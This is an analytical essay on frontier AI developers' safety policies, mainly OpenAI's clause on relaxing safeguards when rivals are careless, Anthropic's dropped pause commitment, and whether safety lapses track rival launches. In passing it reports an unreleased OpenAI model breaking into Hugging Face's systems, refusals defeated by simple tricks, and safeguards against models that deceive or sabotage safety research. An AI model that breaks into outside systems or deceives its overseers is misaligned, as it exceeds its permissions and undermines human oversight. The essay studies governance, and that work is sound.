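| Limit on weaker safeguards | They must still "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No meaningful rise in overall risk, and still more protective than the rival's |
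| What OpenAI must publish | Its general reasoning for releasing the model | An acknowledgement of the change, and information supporting the comparison |

A rival's model could therefore affect a decision without the disclosure that section 4.3 requires. If the group believes that attackers can already get what they need from a competitor, it might conclude that fairly light safeguards are sufficient for OpenAI's model. OpenAI would not have lowered any stated requirement, so it would have no adjustment to acknowledge.

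The framework offers some protection against this. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning when it makes a major release, and to publish information about the safeguards for models above the High threshold. But it can summarize or redact these disclosures, and it does not have to explain how much weight it gave to a competitor's model.

Including baseline risk also makes sense because any serious assessment has to consider what attackers can already do. That may call for more caution, for instance if someone could combine two companies' models. Rivals' releases can affect how much protection an OpenAI biology model needs, but not whether it counts as High. The test for High compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots.

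### An example with a biology model

In a hypothetical case, a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and simple tricks defeat its refusals. OpenAI has a model of similar ability nearly ready. Normally, OpenAI would have to protect its model against theft and misuse before releasing it. OpenAI's suggested protections against misuse include training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask for, and limiting access to vetted users.

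To use section 4.3, OpenAI would first test the rival's model. If the model is on sale or free to download, OpenAI can run its own biology tests on it and try to get round its safeguards. The clause also covers a model the rival has built but not released. OpenAI would then have little to test and would struggle to confirm anything rigorously.

OpenAI would then estimate how much harm weaker safeguards would add. Suppose the rival's model would help 40 people make a weapon. OpenAI's model would help two of those 40 with full safeguards, and ten people with weaker ones. If all ten could get the same help from the rival, the total would stay at 40. If five of them could not, perhaps because the rival has banned them, the total would rise to 45. OpenAI would have to decide whether that one-eighth increase is meaningful.

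If OpenAI decided that the increase in risk was not meaningful, it could announce an adjustment and then accept a model that is easier to trick, or open its biology features to people it has not vetted. It could not lower its safeguards all the way to the rival's level, keep the change secret or relax its safeguards against cyberattacks. It is less clear whether OpenAI could relax its protection against theft, because the framework usually lists security controls separately from safeguards, but section 4.4 uses "safeguards" for both.

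The third condition would hardly constrain OpenAI if the rival had let anyone download its model. Users can remove the refusals from a downloaded model, and its developer can't monitor what they do with it. Almost any model running on OpenAI's servers would have more protective safeguards, so OpenAI's own estimate of overall risk would be the only real limit.

If the rival kept the model on its own servers, it might fix its safeguards a few months later. People who could have used either model would then depend on OpenAI's, so OpenAI's weaker safeguards would start to add risk. Section 4.3 does not explicitly require OpenAI to restore the stronger ones. OpenAI might never need section 4.3 if the Safety Advisory Group had already taken the rival's model into account under section 4.2 and found the weaker safeguards sufficient.

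### Whether the clause is still in force, and whether OpenAI has used it

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document at the centre of the dispute over missing risk tiers, has no equivalent clause. Under that framework, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. But the new document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still treats as its foundation.

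OpenAI designates the newer document as its framework under California's SB 53, and that document lacks the voluntary framework's exception for careless rivals. In the biology example, even if OpenAI made an adjustment under section 4.3, the newer document would still require it to keep risk at acceptable levels, though OpenAI has considerable freedom to decide what is acceptable.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the older framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Its post *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update when it cited the framework. OpenAI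 does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so section 4.3 seems to remain in force.

OpenAI also does not appear to have invoked section 4.3. Because the clause requires a public acknowledgement, the lack of one is reasonable evidence that the company has not used it. Outsiders cannot infer anything about section 4.2 from the lack of an acknowledgement.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justified the model's release by arguing that its own safeguards were sufficient, not by pointing to rivals' models. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work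 being monitored.

OpenAI took these steps without waiting for its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI weakens its safety commitments whenever a rival does not slow down. The evidence is weak because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems, which gave OpenAI its own reason to slow down.

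The slowdown was also only partial, as OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Its 2025 rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards, so whether it complied depends on when it had specified them. Any doubt about its compliance therefore concerns the rule on halting, not the clause about rivals.

### Similar clauses at other developers

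The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition. Google argues that some precautions protect society only if all relevant developers take them, and warns that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The passage doesn't require Google to confirm what a rival has done, announce a change or stay ahead of the least careful developer, so it commits Google to less than section 4.3 commits OpenAI, although it attracted less attention.

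Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, makes this comparison part of its definition of danger. Its most serious category is for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not belong in that category. OpenAI's biology threshold is harder to avoid this way because its baseline is fixed in 2021. Anthropic has also made some of its promises depend on what other developers do.

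A commitment that depends on rivals can also make a developer more cautious. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have much effect on how AI changes society. That belief gives the company a reason to keep up with rivals even when its aim is safety. OpenAI's 2026 principles are less definite than the Charter's promise. They say the company expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further.

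### The argument over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already create. Safeguards can block legitimate biologists and people trying to fix security flaws, and OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, safeguards still obstruct this work but prevent less harm, which is the argument for considering marginal risk. A charity with no customers to lose could accept that argument, so a clause based on marginal risk is not in itself a sign of commercial pressure.

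The marginal-risk argument has a problem when several developers use it at once. If five companies each offer a model that would help the same ten attackers, withdrawing any one model would prevent nothing, because the attackers could use the other four. Each company can correctly claim that its marginal risk is zero, yet withdrawing all five models would prevent all of the harm. A rule based only on marginal risk can therefore permit all five releases, which together cause the harm.

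The comparison can also lower standards one company at a time. If every developer adopted section 4.3, one careless release could allow all the others to lower their standards to just above that release's. The condition on overall risk should prevent this if each company accounts for how the others will respond, but a company that considers only its own next release could miss the cumulative effect.

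In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, judged the new version better than the old one but far from adequate, and not much of a commitment. He objected that OpenAI had not specified its response to Critical capabilities, and that High capability in AI self-improvement triggered only security controls. If the original requirement is this loose, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a developer has lowered it or just read it generously. The public acknowledgement in section 4.3 is therefore useful only when OpenAI agrees that it has changed something.

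In theory, a conditional promise might make rivals more careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, each can hold back because it can respond if the other speeds up. A rival that expects OpenAI to relax its safeguards in response has less to gain from cutting corners. But section 4.3 is a weak deterrent. OpenAI must confirm the facts first and remain stricter than the rival, so the rival would keep much of its advantage.

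OpenAI has since proposed a different solution in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), which calls for safety standards that all developers would share. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of that post, reports that OpenAI argued a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, and that it described its own recent pause as commercially costly. Under shared standards, a careless company would be breaking the rules, whereas under section 4.3 its carelessness could give OpenAI a reason to relax its own standards.

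### What the clause is evidence of

A clause like section 4.3 might show that a company expects competitive pressure, is inclined to yield to it, or is being honest about what any company would do. OpenAI expected in 2025 that a less careful rival might appear. But section 4.3 justifies responding only on the ground that doing so would add little risk, and the argument about falling behind appeared in another document more than a year later. The two documents support the premise that rivalry can make developers less careful, at least as a description of what OpenAI believes. They don't show that OpenAI's past lapses happened when pressure was high.

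A clause that lets a developer weaken its safety promises if a rival cuts corners is poor evidence that the developer would give way under pressure, because a company can give way without having written one. Suppose 60% of developers that would give way publish such a clause, and 50% of those that would hold firm publish one too because they want to be open about an unlikely case. Finding the clause then makes the odds that a developer would give way only 1.2 times as high as before.

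In section 4.3, OpenAI promises a public acknowledgement and evidence that it remains stricter than its rival. A company that wanted only an excuse would have little reason to promise either, so the section looks more like candour. Section 4.2 weakens that impression because it lets OpenAI take the same rivals into account with much less disclosure.

The similar clauses in several developers' frameworks don't prove that competitive pressure is responsible, because the developers did not write them independently. In its footnotes, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for which capabilities to track, and Anthropic's with a parallel approach to safety reports. Developers could also have copied one another's ideas about rivals, or shared the same assumptions from the start.

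A developer's behaviour after a rival's release would be better evidence of why it relaxes safeguards than the text of its framework. If the reason is marginal risk, the developer should relax them only when the rival's model gives attackers help they could not already get. A well-protected model that wins customers creates commercial pressure but gives attackers little help. If a developer weakens its safeguards after that kind of release, marginal risk can't be the explanation, and competitive pressure becomes much more likely.

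## Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, and how far a company's own reasons count

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause, mainly because of what competitors might do, it said. The company was blaming its own lapse on its circumstances. How much that explanation proves depends on what Anthropic had promised before, what it promises now, and how reliably companies usually describe their own motives.

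### How the exception for rivals grew

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, quotes the policy's example, in which a "clearly bad actor" is building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI would be useful in stopping it. A commercial rival with mediocre safeguards would not have qualified as such an emergency.

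The second version, from October 2024, had a broader exception in a footnote, which no longer required the rival to be reckless. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate the risk.

The main text gave a firmer impression. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept risks acceptable.

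Under the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it starts with more modest safeguards and promises stronger ones only if its rivals have them or it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knows little about its rivals, it is now left with the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones.

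Security against theft is an example. Anthropic still promises to maintain the protections it already had, whatever other developers do. But it now lists protection against theft by hostile states among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. Anthropic (2026) said on its updates page that this only clarified a freedom it already had. None of the later versions restored the promise. The latest appears to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July.

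### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's remaining promises about competitors are in Appendix A of the policy, which sets out three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises | Whether it will delay its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
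| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge | Yes, until it has matched them |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

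The first promise fits Armstrong's model of a race, in which a developer far ahead of its rivals can take more precautions without losing. The promise also ends when the lead ends, even if the risk is still not contained.

In the second scenario, one competitor without strong safety measures is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. Suppose five competitors were close to a highly capable model and each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safety measures. The chance that all five did would be only about one in three, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they did. The third scenario can also apply to less capable models, but it excludes safeguards that would burden Anthropic more than the competitor.

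None of the three requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the company says it is preparing for. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. OpenAI's clause reverses the burden of proof, since OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before relaxing its own safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has described Anthropic's commitments about competitors as a signal of intentions, not a robust solution to the coordination problem.

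The first two scenarios became relevant in practice in November 2026. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

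*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, in a filing for its share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Appendix A covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so the first two scenarios could already apply, depending on how soon the expected models arrive and what Anthropic knows about its competitors. The filing didn't give a date for those models, and the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

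Anthropic had made this threshold harder to cross in July. Version 3.1 compared the speed of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen without such help. The company said it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-reinforcing progress, which it had found hard to define. The revision could also delay when the first two scenarios bind Anthropic, although neither scenario's wording changed.

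### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone is a collective action problem:

1. Catastrophic risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace.
3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
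4. The world could therefore end up less safe, so a careful developer should not commit itself to pausing alone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time much the same in February 2026: unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

The conclusion depends heavily on the third step. Losing Anthropic's influence makes the world less safe only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and if its presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its own models add. Any developer that trusts its own judgement can make both claims about itself, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic would also lose revenue if it fell behind. A company worried about its influence would make the same decision as one worried about its sales, so we can't tell from the decision which worry was stronger.

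Anthropic adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The same words were still in the policy in July. By its own account, the company was responding to pressure it expected and not to a particular launch. This makes its explanation hard to test by timing. A rival's release in the same week could be a coincidence, and the absence of one would not disprove the explanation. To test it, outsiders would need an independent record of what Anthropic expected.

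Karnofsky gives a longer account, in which competition is only part of the reason. He argues, among other things, that the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it.

Anthropic had reported a difficulty of this kind on 10 February, when it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the existing threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed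 both the threshold and the requirement.

That sequence supports Karnofsky's account, because the threshold was causing trouble before anyone had to justify the new policy. It also fits a less generous interpretation, that Anthropic dropped an obligation shortly before it would have come due.

Karnofsky also argues that some of the old requirements were unachievable. Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach the higher thresholds within about two years. He saw no way to protect those models against the best-resourced states by then without a pause, possibly lasting years, or restrictions with a similar effect. He thinks safety targets motivate a company best when they are ambitious but achievable, and he credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons. He sees the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws, and he had wanted it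 sooner.

On this account, Anthropic dropped the promise because it was badly designed, not because of the company's culture or circumstances. A developer with no rivals might also discover that it had promised something impossible. But competition matters indirectly. A developer can accept a pause of several years much more easily when nobody can overtake it, and without rivals Anthropic would have had less to lose by declaring a threshold crossed.

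### A mixed verdict from outside

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead with a model, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

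Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the footnote in the second version already gave the company a way to avoid pausing.

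They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on the footnote, which would have tempted it to understate its models' marginal risk. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why and add other measures, and they point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They argue that whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

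The early record on the roadmap is good but limited. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared it with the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic chose this goal partly because it seemed achievable, and it assessed the result itself. Meeting such a goal is much easier than stopping work on a valuable model.

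Many critics were angrier about the broken expectation than about the new text. They argued that Anthropic had presented the promise as binding and that people had relied on it, some in choosing where to work. Some said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression but says the company always expected to revise the old policy, perhaps drastically. He has also questioned how many people made important plans because of it.

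Critics who thought the promise had no exceptions were mistaken, but they were right that Anthropic gave up something substantial. The footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a rival first met a certain condition. The promise still bound the company in all other cases, and Anthropic rewrote the policy without invoking the exception.

Williams and Freund also ask why Anthropic didn't promise more on its own. It could have set a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every model above a set capability level. A company would lose far less ground to competitors by doing either than by pausing. If collective action were the only obstacle, Anthropic should have been willing to make promises like these, so their absence suggests that it also wanted flexibility for its own sake. Karnofsky says as much when he explains that his experience with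 the old policy made him favour fewer rigid commitments.

### How companies explain their own results

Researchers have studied companies' explanations of their own performance since at least the early 1980s, mostly by analyzing the letters to shareholders that open annual reports. Bettman and Weitz (1983), in *Attributions in the Board Room*, coded the explanations in 181 letters from 1972, a good year for American business, and 1974, a bad one. Companies were more likely to attribute bad results than good ones to causes that were external, temporary and beyond their control.

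Managers can show this pattern without being dishonest. They plan for success, so they naturally attribute a good result to the plan and a bad one to something unforeseen. Bettman and Weitz concluded that a wish to look good could not fully explain their findings.

Staw, McKechnie and Puffer (1983), in *The Justification of Organizational Performance*, analysed letters from 81 companies with either strong or weak results. They also found self-serving explanations, which were associated with later rises in the share price. Investors may have believed the explanations, or companies with good prospects may have written more confident letters and seen their shares rise anyway.

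However, companies don't always blame outside forces. Salancik and Meindl (1984), in *Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control*, followed 18 American companies over 18 years. Those with erratic results claimed more responsibility than stable companies did, for bad results as well as good ones. When they blamed their environment for a bad result, they tended to announce a response at the same time, such as a change of executives. Salancik and Meindl interpreted this as an attempt by managers with little real control over events to appear to have it.

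These studies are about profits, and they could not establish the true cause of each result. They show that companies choose explanations that suit them, but not how often those explanations are false. Recessions do reduce profits, for example, so a company that blames one can be right even though the explanation suits it.

Anthropic has used both kinds of explanation. In October 2024, it disclosed four small failures to follow the first version of its policy. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late, which it said had allowed its staff to improve them. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Like the companies with erratic results, Anthropic accepted responsibility and announced a remedy. In 2026, it pointed to other developers instead. The shareholder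 letters are a reason to discount both explanations somewhat, but not to reject either.

### When to believe a stated reason

A stated reason deserves more weight if the company gave it before the lapse, if the company has to give something up to act on it, and if it matches the company's internal records. Anthropic's explanation meets the first condition fairly well. The company had written about reckless rivals in 2023 and about merely less careful ones in 2024, so it did not invent the concern when it dropped the promise in 2026. But the early exceptions covered much less than the eventual change, and a concern about emergencies in 2023 is weak evidence that ordinary competition justified a new starting point three years later.

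It is harder to apply the test of whether an explanation hurts the company that gives it. Dropping the promise spared Anthropic a possible pause, so its explanation supported a decision that served its commercial interest. But admitting the change openly lost it some trust. A company that really believes it faces a collective action problem should want rules that bind everyone, including itself. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to secure such rules than its own reasoning called for.

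Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further, proposing laws that would require outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit the speed of development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the same day that the company was pausing the general release of new models. The pause is a stronger sign of good faith than the proposal, because Anthropic sacrifices little by proposing a law that has not passed.

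Anthropic has also given investors a similar explanation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the share-offering filing, concludes that the company will not act alone to slow the industry's progress and expects to lose to rivals unless it has AI that improves itself. Such statements deserve more weight than a blog post because companies can be sued for misleading investors. But investors also like to hear that a company won't give up its lead, so this reason is a convenient one to give them.

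Internal records would be the best test, and an outside evaluator, METR, has already used some to check a different claim. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to AI progress accelerating "by less than a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version of the report, and Zinner reports that it calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures there. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed that the factor was further below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by mid-July.

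METR was checking how capable the models were, not why Anthropic changed its policy. Evidence about motives would have to come from drafts, messages and minutes written before February 2026. Such records should exist, because Anthropic's rules require its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy to propose any change, and its board to approve it after consulting the Trust. Karnofsky's account becomes more convincing if the records deal mostly with thresholds that staff could no longer assess honestly. If they deal mostly with lost customers or an approaching funding round, competitive pressure contributed to the change, but in a more commercial form than Anthropic described in public.

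## Whether AI developers' lapses follow rival launches and funding needs

Premise 2 of the argument from pressure is that developers lapse when competitive pressure on them is high. Outsiders have seen few of the internal records that would show a developer's motives, so people who defend the premise mostly rely on timing. For example, a rival launches a model, and soon afterwards the developer fails to publish a safety report.

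The table lists eight of the best-known lapses and disputed cases from 2024 to 2026. Rival launches include only major general-purpose models from the leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI).

| Case | Promise | What happened | Latest earlier launch by a rival | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | To test new models rigorously | Staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into one week | Meta's Llama 3, 25 days earlier | Valuation of $86 billion in January |
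| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | To publish a safety report on each significant new model | The model card came out 22 days late | OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 26 days earlier | Profits from Google's other businesses |
| OpenAI's testing times, reported in April 2025 | To allow more time for tests after GPT-4o | Testers had only days | No single date | Valuation of $300 billion in March |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | To publish a safety report on each significant new model | OpenAI published none, saying the model was not at the frontier | Meta's Llama 4, 9 days earlier | Valuation of $300 billion in March |
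| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, 28 August 2025 | Not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test | xAI released it with a score of 71.9% | OpenAI's GPT-5, 21 days earlier | Private investors |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | To add safeguards against misaligned behaviour at High cyber capability | OpenAI released it apparently without them | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the same day | Valuation of $730 billion by the spring |
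| Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think update, 12 February 2026 | To run new evaluations after a material rise in performance | Google cited evaluations of an older model | GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, 7 days earlier | Profits from Google's other businesses |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026 | To place each model in a risk tier for four dangers | OpenAI published no tiers | Differs between the three releases | Seeking $30 billion in September |

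The developers dispute most of these cases. Even if all eight were clear lapses, the dates alone would not show that rivals caused them. Showing that would require separate evidence that a rival's launch led the developer to set an early release date, and that this date left too little time for the safety work.

### GPT-4o and the launch date

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and the company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. A member of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests were completed in a single week but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed".

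The team had expected the problem, and in April it agreed a fallback plan with OpenAI's leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. It also rehearsed the tests, arranged for human evaluators to be ready in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to review the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners, and staff had expected the model to pass. The White House pledge didn't say how long testing should take, so this is less clearly a broken promise than a missing report would be.

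However, one week is short by the standard of the European Union's later code of practice for AI developers, which suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes, though, that evaluators often get much less.

Staff and the company therefore agree that the launch date put the tests under time pressure. The evidence that a rival determined the date is weaker. The Post's article doesn't mention a rival, and the claim comes from families suing OpenAI over the suicides of relatives who had used ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that in the first of these cases, the Raine family alleged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the deadline to compete with Google.

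A later complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges more specifically that Altman learned Google would unveil its Gemini model on 14 May, scrapped a plan to release GPT-4o later in the year, and ordered a launch on 13 May. The complaint cites sources for many other claims but not this one. The lawyers may have records that support it, or may have inferred it from the two dates.

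If the allegation is true, OpenAI was reacting to a launch that had not happened yet. The most recent rival launch, Llama 3, had come 25 days earlier, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it mattered. A measure of pressure based on the days since a rival's last launch would therefore rate the best-documented case on the list as fairly low pressure.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI rushed its safety work before GPT-4o. William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. According to Tech Justice Law, former board member Helen Toner testified that Altman decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI announced that model in November 2023, when no competitor had a model as good as GPT-4, so the decision is hard to attribute to pressure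 from a close rival. Skipping the review did not break a public commitment, because the review was an internal procedure.

### Shorter tests in 2025

After GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had committed to allowing more time for testing. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that the company had instead cut testing time. Testers now had days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months.

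*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper's account came from eight people familiar with the matter. Both summaries link the shorter tests to OpenAI's race against its competitors. This is fairly good evidence that the company's testing suffered as competition intensified, but it describes a trend that can't be matched to a particular launch.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) gives such a trend a single date, listing OpenAI's reduction in testing under 10 April 2025, around the day the newspaper reported it. The cuts must have begun before that report, and possibly long before Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April. The listed date could make them look like a response to that release.

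### Cases where the link is mostly a date

Google did not mention competition when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had evaluated the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* records that on 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said the card was missing because the company considered the release experimental. On 28 April, twelve days after publishing the card, Google added that outside testers had taken part, but did not name them.

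If Google had finished its tests, a shortage of testing time can't explain the delay. Google may have released the model before anyone had time to write up the results, which would support premise 2. Or it may have treated documentation as something to do later, which would suggest a habit. No employee has publicly said which explanation is right.

OpenAI also cited the type of model to explain why it published no report on GPT-4.1. A day after releasing GPT-4.1, it revised its Preparedness Framework. It stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people and, as former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out, no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, as saying that competitive pressure really governed its decisions. He may be right, but he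 was commenting from outside the company.

OpenAI had also launched its Deep Research tool on 2 February that year and published the safety report weeks later. The late report in February and the absence of one in April are consistent with either constant competitive pressure or habit.

The commercial motive is clearer for the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the model as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. It was OpenAI's first model with High capability in cybersecurity, and the company's framework called for safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

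OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. It gave this interpretation in the safety report released with the model, so no one could have known of the exception beforehand.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, but OpenAI can't have chosen its safeguards in response to a model that had been out for a few hours. If competition affected the choice, the pressure came from Anthropic winning coding customers over the preceding months, or from what OpenAI expected Anthropic to do next. No OpenAI staff have said publicly that the company left out the safeguards to save time.

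A week later, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and then added that Google had carried out more. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, Google gave users the model a week before it published the documentation. That would fit a company in a hurry, but the timing of the releases is again the only evidence that Google was hurrying.

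The missing risk tiers are the hardest of these cases to attribute to pressure from a particular rival. Forlini reports that OpenAI left them out for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Because the omission stayed the same over three months, it looks more like a single decision about which framework to follow than three rushed omissions. If so, counting it as three lapses would count one decision three times.

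Weakened commitments, such as Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, are even harder to match to a launch because a developer can rewrite its policy at any time.

### Whether lapses follow funding needs

OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in January 2024 to $300 billion in March 2025 and $730 billion by the spring of 2026. Tech Justice Law connects the first increase to GPT-4o, alleging that the rushed launch "was successful" for the valuation. But OpenAI released many other products during those fourteen months, and the complaint doesn't identify any investor or funding deadline that influenced the launch date.

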